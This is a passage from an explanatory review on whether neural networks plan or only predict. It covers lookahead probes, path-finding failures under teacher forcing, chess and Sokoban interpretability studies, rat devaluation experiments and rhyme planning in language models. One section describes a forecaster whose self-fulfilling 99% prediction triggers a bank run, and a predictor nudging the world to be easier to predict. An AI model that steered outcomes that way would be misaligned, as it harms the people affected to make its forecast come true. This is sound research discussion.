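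Rofin and colleagues then deleted features one at a time from Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. If pre-caching explained the model's lookahead, the features with the largest effects on later predictions should also be the most useful for decoding upcoming tokens. These features were instead less useful at every distance up to five tokens ahead. They conclude that lookahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning. Their decoder was a single linear map fitted to varied text, so it could have missed a mechanism that operates only in special cases, such as rhyming verse.

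Pre-caching doesn't necessarily involve lookahead. A stored sine, for example, is computed from a number the network has already seen and doesn't represent any later token.

If one vector has to serve both the current prediction and later ones, the two jobs may compete. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this by giving the transformer two slots per token. It reads the token in the first slot and predicts the next token in the second. Later positions can always read the first slot, but can read the second only for a short distance. A control network had the same extra computation but used the second slot both to predict and to store information. These are the losses for the smallest and largest networks:

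| Parameters | Standard | Extra computation only | Separate slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separate slots did best at all five sizes tested. Monea and colleagues emphasise that the slots' advantage over the standard network grows with size, but the control accounts for that growth. The part of the advantage due to separation stays at about 0.02. So the two jobs compete in a standard transformer, with no sign in these results that the competition gets worse in larger networks.

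### When teacher forcing hides the hard step

Some tasks can't be done well without lookahead, and teacher forcing can make it harder to learn. In Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, the task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several separate arms lead out from one node. For example:

- 7 → 12 → 30 → 4
- 7 → 25 → 9 → 18
- 7 → 3 → 41 → 22

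The network receives the connections in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (18), and must output 7, 25, 9, 18. The numbers change in every example, so it can't memorise answers. The simplest method is to work backwards: 18 comes from 9, which comes from 25, so the first step from 7 is to 25.

During training, however, the network is given the correct earlier nodes. Given 25, it can find 9 by looking up a single connection, and it can find 18 the same way. It soon learns this shortcut, which leaves 25 as the only token that needs the backward method. One token is very little to learn from, because a partly correct method gets it wrong just as a useless one does.

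Small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba all failed in this way. On graphs with d arms, they found the right path about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training them to write the path backwards from the goal made the task learnable. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

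The loss does penalise this failure. With five arms, guessing the first node gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, while a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero there. So the best next-token predictor would solve the task, but training doesn't find it. These networks go wrong at the first step, so the failure isn't due to errors accumulating during generation, where a 1% chance of error per token becomes an 87% chance of at least one error over 200 tokens.

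The result has held up in its original form but is narrow. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reproduced the failure with 300,000 training examples. But Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the task learnable with several small changes that kept next-token prediction and teacher forcing. These included replacing some of the earlier answer tokens with random ones, placing goals partway along the arms, and mixing arms of different lengths. He thinks they work because they give the network practice on shorter versions of the problem. None worked well as the graphs grew, and his largest graphs had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm.

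Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning. In one experiment, he had networks begin by pairing each arm's first node with its last, so they didn't have to choose an arm at that stage. The networks learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs, so the difficulty seems to be following a chain of connections rather than choosing between arms. Even a network that succeeds by tracing back from the goal never has to consider the other arms, so it uses lookahead without planning in the sense used here.

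Next-token training does much better when the graph is always the same. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), networks memorised the connections of one graph with up to 50,000 nodes. They then found the first node on paths they hadn't seen, with up to 100% accuracy, even when training scored only that node. The networks had given nodes on the same arm similar vectors, so they only had to pick the neighbour of the start whose vector was most similar to the goal's, instead of following a long chain of look-ups. This arrangement appeared even when the networks had learned only individual connections. The original failure remained when the prompt contained a new graph.

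Other researchers have changed the training objective to reward lookahead directly. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training networks to predict several upcoming tokens at once improved performance on path-finding and two kinds of puzzle. It also proves that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, this training teaches the network to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backwards. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), the network runs several steps ahead on its own internal states before it commits to certain tokens, and training compares those steps with the true continuation. This improved performance on mazes and Sudoku. Both methods still reward only the prediction of recorded answers, so they encourage lookahead without rewarding outputs for their effects.

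### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike recorded text, people can react to a prediction. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If the forecast is below 50%, or if there is no forecast, few depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails only if a large loan goes bad, which has a 10% chance. If the forecast is 50% or more, so many depositors withdraw that the bank has a 99% chance of failing.

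Forecasts of 10% and 99% are then both correct. After a forecast of 30%, the bank would fail only 10% of the time, and after a forecast of 70%, it would fail 99% of the time, so both of those forecasts are wrong. The 99% forecast has a lower expected loss than the 10% forecast (0.06 versus 0.33) because a bank run makes the outcome almost certain.

Perdomo and colleagues gave a general framework for this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if, on the outcomes its predictions bring about, no other model would have had lower loss. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the outcomes its own predictions would bring about. Both correct bank forecasts are stable, but only the 99% forecast is optimal.

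*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that we can check stability in hindsight, but to check optimality we would need to know what would have happened under other predictions. A record of weeks with a 99% forecast would contain almost only failures, and nobody could learn from it that a lower forecast would usually have saved the bank. A stable model can also be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for stable models reach the highest possible loss. The bank example has a different problem, which is that the most accurate forecast ruins the bank.

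Abram Demski had explored a similar danger in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a forecasting system whose apparent purpose is accuracy. Its answers change what happens: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes this line and lists a second problem from the story, that the system nudges the world towards being easier to predict. The 99% forecast has both problems.

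Whether training would favour such a forecast depends on how outcomes enter the training:

| Training setup | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|
| Predict old records from weeks without a published forecast | 10% |
| Publish forecasts, fit the next one to the outcomes, and repeat | 10% or 99%, depending on the first forecast |
| Publish many different forecasts and reinforce the most accurate | 99% |
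| Publish many different forecasts and reinforce those after which the bank survives | Anything below 50% |
| Score only forecasts kept secret until the week is over | 10% |

The second and third setups both use published forecasts and both reward accuracy, but they treat the effect of the forecast differently. If q is the forecast and g(q) the chance of failure once it is public, the expected loss is

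L(q) = −g(q) ln q − (1 − g(q)) ln(1 − q)

Fitting a forecast to past outcomes changes q while treating g as fixed. If the first forecast is 30%, the bank fails in 10% of weeks, so the next forecast is 10% and stays there. If the first forecast is 70%, the next is 99%. The third setup also accounts for how g changes with q, so it can find forecasts that lower the loss by causing a run. But it has to try forecasts on both sides of 50%, because small changes around 10% only increase the loss.

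Ordinary pretraining is like the first setup, since the text exists before the network predicts it. A loop like the second arises when developers train new models on web pages that earlier models wrote or influenced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the general pattern, in which developers optimise a model, its deployment changes the data, and they optimise again. Each round of training still treats its data as fixed, so the loop can settle on a self-confirming forecast even though training doesn't reward that forecast for its effects.

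A forecaster can also reach such an answer after training has ended. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, operators keep asking a system the same question, and it takes its previous answer into account, until the answer stops changing. If the bank forecaster learns that someone has published a forecast of 70%, it should answer 99%, and if that is published too, it should answer 99% again. It doesn't need to know that the earlier forecasts were its own. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) similarly imagines a predictor that appears in its own world model as just another object.

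### Training on outcomes

Developers of current assistants and agents add reinforcement learning after pretraining, and this does reward outputs for their consequences. In the blog post *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) compares the two. In pretraining, a token becomes more likely because it came next in an existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, a checker scores the result, and a token becomes more likely if the text containing it scored well.

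In the simplest version, the update for one piece of text is proportional to

R × Σₜ ∂ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)/∂θ

where R is the reward for the whole text and θ stands for the weights. Every token shares in the final reward, so an early token can benefit from what it leads to. In the example with A and B, suppose the model earns a reward if the word after its choice matches a word drawn from the original distribution. It would succeed every time after B but only one time in eight after A, so training would push it towards B.

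At a fork where 70% of drivers take the coast road, pretraining teaches a network to give that road a probability of 0.7. Only 40% of drivers on the coast road arrive on time, compared with 90% on the inland road. If the network is then trained to choose roads itself and earns a reward of 1 for arriving on time, its average reward is 0.4p + 0.9(1 − p), where p is its probability of taking the coast road. Reducing p always raises the average reward, so training lowers p until the network nearly always takes the inland road.

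Trying out actions also removes the error caused by slow drivers who prefer the coast. If the network directs all 1,000 drivers in that example, its choice of road no longer depends on who is driving. The rewards then reflect the true effects of the roads, so training favours the coast, the better road.

But a network can learn to act well in this way without planning. Training makes the comparison over many trials, and the network may keep only the resulting habit. McGoldrick contrasts a system that predicts grandmasters' moves with an ideal chess engine that has explored every game and picks the move most likely to win. He is right that "next-move predictor" describes the engine badly, but a table of the engine's best moves would play identically without evaluating anything. Reinforcement learning makes planning more useful when situations vary too much for a stored habit to cover them,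 but even then a high reward doesn't show how the network chose its output.

### Comparing options in text

Assistants often write out several options before answering. For example, an assistant might write that the coast road is closed and the inland road will take 40 minutes, then recommend the inland road. If different written estimates would change its recommendation, the network and its text together meet all four conditions for planning.

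Writing out the steps can help a lot on the star-shaped graphs. A network that first writes the path backwards from the goal only has to look up one connection for each token, and Frydenlund found that networks learn this easily. But when he let them list the nodes of the path in any order before answering, they didn't discover the backward order. So being able to write out intermediate steps isn't enough, and a network may also need examples of useful steps or a reward for finding them.

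Pretraining text can include examples of people comparing options. People write down the arguments for and against a job offer, and chess commentators discuss moves that nobody played. A network that predicts such writing well may continue it by listing options and choosing the one that the comparison favours, without any reinforcement learning. This is one way that learning to predict what planners write can lead to planning. Reinforcement learning can then make the network write comparisons more often and favour the kinds that end in correct answers.

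Some evidence suggests that language models don't determine their written reasoning far in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens of a model's reasoning from its internal activity. For the next two tokens, the top five guesses included the correct one more than half the time, but accuracy then declined. Predictions of more distant tokens succeeded only in tasks where the reasoning followed a regular pattern. This fits the idea that much of the reasoning happens as the text is written, though a model could have settled on an approach before the exact words.

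When an assistant weighs two routes and picks the better one, its planning may come from pretraining, from reinforcement learning or from writing out its reasoning. Testing the same network before reinforcement learning only partly separates these sources. If the network plans only after that training, reinforcement learning may have created the ability or taught the network to use one it already had. Even the network before reinforcement learning may not show what predicting human writing produces, because recent web text includes text written by assistants already trained on outcomes.

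## What evidence would separate planning from world-modelling?

To find out whether a network compares outcomes or has stored the answer, researchers have to change something that would affect only a planner's choice. Suppose three driverless cars take the coast road to work every morning, past a café where their owners have breakfast. The first car predicts which road its owner would choose and takes it. The second turns towards the coast out of habit, whatever lies ahead, because that turn earned rewards during training. The third is a planner. It compares where the two roads lead and chooses the coast road because it places a high value on its owner having breakfast.

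### Five tests

The three cars behave alike on an ordinary morning, but they respond differently to these changes:

| Test | Predictor | Habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Breakfast loses its value, with no new practice at the fork | Changes road only if its owner would | Keeps to the coast | Goes inland |
| 2. An edit to the car's internal map removes the café from the coast road | Changes road only if it works out the owner's choice from the map | Keeps to the coast | Goes inland |
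| 3. An edit makes the rejected inland road look better | Changes road only if it works out the owner's choice by comparing the roads | Keeps to the coast | Becomes more likely to go inland |
| 4. The car gets more computing time on trips with many forks | May predict its owner better | Drives as before | Finds better routes, especially on long trips |
| 5. A new owner prefers the inland road | Goes inland | Keeps to the coast | Keeps to the coast if the aim is its own |

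The first test works only if the car gets no practice at the fork after the change. With practice, the habit would fade because the coast road no longer led to a reward, and the car would eventually behave like the planner. The planner also needs some way to learn that breakfast has lost its value, or its behaviour won't change either.

In the second test, the edit has to change only what the car represents about the coast road, because strengthening the signal for "turn inland" would redirect all three cars.

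The third test requires evidence that the represented outcome of the rejected road affects the choice. Finding traces of the inland road inside a network is not enough, since a predictor may represent both roads simply because its owner might take either. It is also not enough to show that damaging one option makes the others more likely. Most networks turn scores into probabilities that add up to one, so this happens however the network arrived at its scores.

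Extra computing time can help a predictor too, perhaps by letting it infer more about what its owner knows. The benefit is better evidence of planning if it grows with the number of steps a problem needs and the represented route improves at the same time.

The fifth test is whether a predictor chooses by its own aim or its owner's. It is needed because a predictor that compares the roads on its owner's behalf could pass the first four. To find out, we can change the owner and see whether any aim stays the same.

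### Devaluing a reward

Psychologists devised the first test to find out why a rat presses a lever. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits. In a goal-directed action, the animal acts with a representation of the reward in memory. A habit may lead to the same reward, but the animal performs it automatically, without the goal in memory.

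*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, who trained animals to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the animals developed an aversion to the reward. Adams then returned them to the lever, which no longer produced anything. If they had been pressing for the reward, they should now press less.

The lever must produce nothing in the final stage, because otherwise each unpleasant mouthful would weaken even a habit. But any animal will gradually stop pressing a lever that doesn't work, so the experiment needs a comparison group. In the usual design, as *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* explains, half the rats come to dislike the food they worked for, or eat it until they no longer want it. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food.

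A small calculation shows why the groups should differ only if the rats represent the outcome. A simple habit learner stores one number for pressing the lever and adjusts it after every press:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value)

A planner calculates the value from the outcome:

value of pressing = P(food | press) × value of food

Suppose the food is worth 1 before the aversion and −1 after it, as in a simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. In both groups, the habit learner starts the final stage with a stored value of 1, which falls to 0.59 after five presses without food. A planner that predicts food from every press starts with a value of 1 if it has no aversion and −1 if it does, so the groups differ before the first press.

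After moderate training, rats that have come to dislike the food press less than the comparison group. After extensive training, the difference disappears. Researchers have repeated both findings many times in people and animals. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used fullness instead of nausea. Mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of access to the flavour they had worked for than after 45 minutes with another flavour.

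The two kinds of control also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, could still learn to press the lever. But they ignored changes in the food's value even after limited training, which rats normally do only after long practice.

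But failing this test doesn't prove that an animal has a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored the change in value after two or eight training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. Two sessions are hardly enough to form a habit. When the researchers offered a choice between the trained lever and an unfamiliar one, the rats behaved differently in the early and late stages.

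A rat that passes the devaluation test may not be comparing actions either. It needs to represent the food and its current value, but it might not represent anything else it could do. The sight of the lever might remind it of the food, and the memory of nausea might then keep it away. Researchers can rule out this explanation by having the same lever yield one food when the rat pushes it left and another when the rat pushes it right. The rat sees the same lever either way, so if devaluing one food reduces only the movement that earns it, the rat must have linked each movement to its outcome. Even this result shows only that the rat links a single action to a familiar reward, because the task has no sequences of actions to compare.

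### Tolman's mazes

Edward Tolman's experiments tested whether rats learn where food is or only which movements lead to it. In the best-known one, rats learned to reach food by a single indirect path. The researchers then blocked that path and offered 18 others that fanned out in different directions. According to WWNO (2013), a New Orleans radio station, rats that had learned only which movements led to food would probably choose path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old path. Rats with a mental map would choose one like path 6, which pointed towards the food.

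WWNO says that the rats did exactly this, but only 36% of them chose path 6. That is far more than the 6% expected by chance, and path 1 came second with 17%. Several later teams failed to reproduce the result, and a lamp near the food may have given the original rats something to aim for.

Even a clear result would have been evidence that the rats had a map, not that they planned. A rat that represents the direction of the food can take the path closest to that direction without considering where the other paths lead, much as the taxi network steers by its goal compass.

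Another of Tolman's experiments comes closer to the test of value. He and Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it for ten days, then began feeding them at the end of the maze. Almost at once, the rats made about as few wrong turns as others that had found food there from the start. They must have learned much of the layout before they had any reason to use it. Again, they might not have compared whole routes. Once the end of the maze had value, a rat could have chosen the passage at each junction that it associated with getting there.

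Many psychologists and philosophers treat Tolman's 1948 paper on these experiments as an early argument for internal representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading distorts the paper, and that Tolman was continuing a debate among behaviourists. So the phrase "cognitive map" alone isn't enough to show that Tolman meant a model the rat uses to plan.

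### Lookahead in a chess network

Researchers can edit what a network represents about a future step, which they can't do with what a rat represents about the end of a maze. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without the search program that normally explores possible games. The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that receives a position and gives a probability to each legal move. It has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the vector for the square where the piece would land.

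"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They copied the activity on one square from the altered position into Leela as it processed the original. Replacing the layer 10 activity on the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

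They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

The experiment closest to editing a consequence involved attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. In the example, "rook heads" could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked this information but left the third move itself represented. They did the same for other pieces in puzzles that continued beyond the third move, and in 60% of these puzzles the log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5. So Leela's choice depends partly on what a later move would achieve. But they only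 removed the consequence. They did not replace it with another to test whether Leela would switch to the move that the new consequence favoured.

Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles, using only cases where Leela gave two good lines about equal probability. Disrupting the landing square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to start the other line. We would expect the second line to gain whenever the first loses, since probabilities add up to one. The more informative finding is that each line's later move affected how likely Leela was to choose that line.

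This is some evidence that Leela represents more than one future and chooses between them. Cruz also found weak traces of the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, a network might recognise a common pattern that includes the third move's square, and score the first move by that pattern without working out the position that would follow.

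### When lookahead doesn't decide the move

A network can also look ahead correctly and then choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped calculating at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the solution but the final output didn't.

Leela's lookahead still seemed to work in these positions. A probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Disrupting that move's landing square still lowered the chance of the correct first move. The solution involved giving up material in 87.3% of the puzzles, and Leela played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result of the lookahead.

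To test this, Sandmann and colleagues pushed Leela's activity in a direction that reduced its emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This resembles changing the value of an outcome, since Leela's choices changed without new training. But they calculated the direction from its effect on move probabilities, so it may have favoured aggressive moves directly. In a broader set of puzzles, Leela with the same push also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than restore solutions Leela had already found.

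Leela also has an output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the difficult puzzles, this estimate was more favourable for the position after the correct move than for the one after Leela's choice. Someone could have found the better move by comparing the two estimates, but that would require running the network separately on each position. The comparison shows that Leela can evaluate both positions, but not that it had both evaluations available when it chose.

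### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards. Its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its moves would do.

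Bush and colleagues would say that the network plans only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result. They fitted linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions traced routes across the board. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

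To test whether the routes affected the network's behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short path and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long path 98.8% of the time and the box did 80.6% of the time. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. These edits show that the network follows the plan it represents, but they changed the planned actions rather than the predicted results of those actions.

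In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a similar network with 1.29 million parameters. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for moving a box onto a target, and lost 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. A probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they pushed the network into a worse plan and then stopped, it usually formed and followed a better one.

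They also gave the network extra computation by showing it the starting position for several steps without carrying out its moves. Six such steps increased its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly after more than 16. The benefit was larger in levels with longer solutions, and the represented plan became longer and more accurate. The network sometimes gets this extra time by walking in circles, and its plan changes 60% faster while it does so than at other times.

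At that point, the team had found no mechanism that compared plans by their value, and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search in this way. But a later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that particular parts of the network's activity, called channels, correspond directly to directions of movement. High activity on a square in the "right" channel, for example, means that the network plans to push a box right from there. Clearing the stored activity in these channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels.

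The network's weights extend each route one square at a time, which requires part of a model of how moves change positions. When a route hits a wall, negative activity appears there and spreads back along the route, weakening it and letting another route develop. When the researchers changed this activity at the wall from negative to positive in one example level, the network planned a route straight through the wall. The edit made an impossible step appear possible, so this is a clear case where changing the represented consequence of a move changed the plan.

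In another level, two routes of equal length led to the same target. Both were active at first, but each suppressed the other until only the slightly stronger one remained active. Cutting the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active. The network therefore represented the route it rejected as well as the one it chose, and had a mechanism for choosing between them.

The network evaluates these routes crudely. It usually chooses a shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and it doesn't seem to add up the penalty of 0.1 per step. The researchers could use this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. Still, the network represents alternative routes, distinguishes those that reach a target from those that hit a wall, and chooses accordingly. This meets the definition of planning used here, although nobody has tested whether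 the network would change its plan if a particular target lost its value.

### Strong chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) show how well a system can play chess without explicit search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. During play, a simple program runs the transformer on each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

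Against people on Lichess, this system reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. The table compares it with other systems on 10,000 puzzles and against other programs:

| System | What it learned from | Search during play | Puzzles solved | Rating against programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | Stockfish's evaluations | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
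| Leela, policy network only | Games and searches by Leela | No | 88.6% | 2224 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Text, then instructions | No | 66.5% | 1755 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per move | Evaluations by an earlier Stockfish | Yes | 99.8% | 2713 |

Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the transformer's training data, so it couldn't have memorised the puzzles. It evaluated all the legal moves rather than simply learning to copy moves. The complete system has alternatives, an evaluation of each and a rule for selecting one. Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine the network's internal activity, so it's unclear whether the transformer also represents what each move leads to, or recognises features of positions that tend to win.

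More layers helped up to a point. Among smaller networks with the same number of parameters, one with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, one with 16 solved 81.3%, and one with 32 solved 79.5%. More layers let a network do more calculations in sequence, which lookahead would need, but they also help it recognise complex patterns.

The system's mistakes in winning positions are more revealing. When it gives several moves a nearly 100% chance of winning, it may start one winning sequence, switch to another on the next move, and take so long to finish that it draws or loses. A system that compared complete routes to checkmate and kept to the one it chose wouldn't do this. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose among the moves in such positions. The switching shows that the system has no lasting plan, though it doesn't rule out lookahead within a single move.

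### What training on a planner can show

The networks in these experiments learned from rewards or from the results of search. The Sokoban networks received rewards for solving levels. Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformer on evaluations from a chess engine that searches. The version of Leela used in the lookahead experiments learned from an earlier version's searches, including how often each search had visited each move.

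Leela's case is the closest to next-token prediction, because its policy network learned to predict a probability distribution with the same kind of loss. It shows that learning to predict a planner's decisions can produce lookahead. But the search used to train Leela compares many moves in each position and usually favours a strong one. In the difficult puzzles that Leela failed, this search would have given the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. A record of a human game contains only one move for each position, which may be a blunder. A network trained only on human records would get much less information about which moves work, so Leela's results don't show what such a network would learn.

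GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was trained to predict text and then to follow instructions, solved two-thirds of the chess puzzles. This shows that a network can learn a good deal of chess from text, but it doesn't show how the network chooses its moves.

The fifth test needs a network that can predict players with different abilities or aims. Karvonen's chess network is one candidate. Another, mentioned by Ruoss and colleagues, is Maia, which was trained to predict the moves of human players at different levels. If such a network predicts a weak move for a weak player, its output depends on the player it is predicting rather than on an aim of its own to win. Including players who were trying to lose would make the test sharper.

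### The tests and their results

| Test | Rats | Leela's policy network | Sokoban networks | Transformer trained on Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an outcome's value | Pass after moderate training, fail after extensive | Suggestive: less emphasis on safety changes the move | Not tested | Not tested |
| Edit a represented consequence | Not tested | Partial pass: blocking a later move's effects weakens the first move | Pass: an edit at a wall sends the plan through it | Not tested |
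| Find rejected alternatives that affect the choice | Not tested | Partial pass: two lines compete | Pass: two routes compete until one wins | A program compares the moves; nobody has tested the network itself |
| Give more computation | Not tested | Not tested: each run has a fixed length | Pass: plans improve, with more benefit on longer levels | Inconclusive: more layers help, up to a point |
| Change whose behaviour the system predicts | Doesn't apply | Not tested | Doesn't apply | Not tested |

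### When behaviour can't decide

A system could pass any finite set of behavioural tests without planning if it had stored the right response to every situation in them. The stored responses could even depend on how much each outcome matters. A car could have one entry for mornings when breakfast matters and another for mornings when it doesn't, and it would pass the devaluation test without comparing the roads. With 20 outcomes that might each matter or not, it would need about a million entries for every fork, but no behavioural result could rule them out.

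This explanation is less plausible for real networks because they have too few parameters. A Sokoban level with 40 open squares has about 3 × 10¹¹ arrangements of four boxes, four targets and the player, and the walls can vary too. A network with 1.29 million parameters can't have a separate entry for each arrangement. It could still have a compact set of rules that gives the right move in nearly all of them. If a network using such rules always chose the same moves as one that compares routes, we couldn't distinguish them by behaviour alone.

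Editing a system's internal representation can help separate planning from world-modelling, if researchers know where to make the edit. Removing a wall from a planner's internal map can produce a new route through the gap, but a table of stored moves has no represented wall to remove. If a planner filled in the table, whether the system "plans" depends on whether "the system" means the table alone or the whole process that created it.

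Internal tests can also miss planning. A program could start with a rough plan, repeatedly simulate a different possible world, and adjust the plan slightly towards what would work in that world. It would choose actions for their outcomes but never store a single best model of the world. Someone who searched its memory for such a model to edit would find none, even though the program was planning.

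## Do language models settle later words before writing earlier ones?

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the first. A language model could write most of the second line and find a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. Rhymes are useful for studying which it does because the first line restricts the last word of the second, while the words just before that last word usually allow several endings.

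### Decoding upcoming words

Pal and colleagues (2023) used a model's activity at a single position to decode tokens several places ahead, but they didn't call this planning. Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories and trained probes to predict properties of the stories from the models' activity on the prompt. They treated successful predictions as evidence of planning.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that a future word can be predictable even if the model hasn't planned it. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict that 8 and 10 will follow, but the model needs only the last number to write the next one.

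Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a version of the story experiment, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of the four most common animals would appear. In Llama-3 8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from another prompt. If this activity determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal, but it did so less than 10% of the time.

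This shows that the decoded information didn't determine the animal on its own. It doesn't rule out an earlier choice, because the model could still read the rest of the original prompt and choose the same animal again. But planning the animal would have been of little use in these stories, because the words before it, as in "a small, curious fox", would suit many animals.

How far ahead a probe can predict also depends on the text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) fitted probes to large open models while the models continued varied passages. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the first line on average, and probes at the end of that line predicted it much better. This suggests that models represent a distant word more clearly when the text restricts what it can be. However, the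 first line itself narrows down the rhyme, so a probe could succeed even if the model hasn't chosen a word.

### A rhyme word that changes the line

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

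When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The edit changed the last word and removed the comparison leading up to it. The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the newline made the line end with that word 70% of the time. One new line described a world wet and green after rain. Similar edits at other tokens had no effect.

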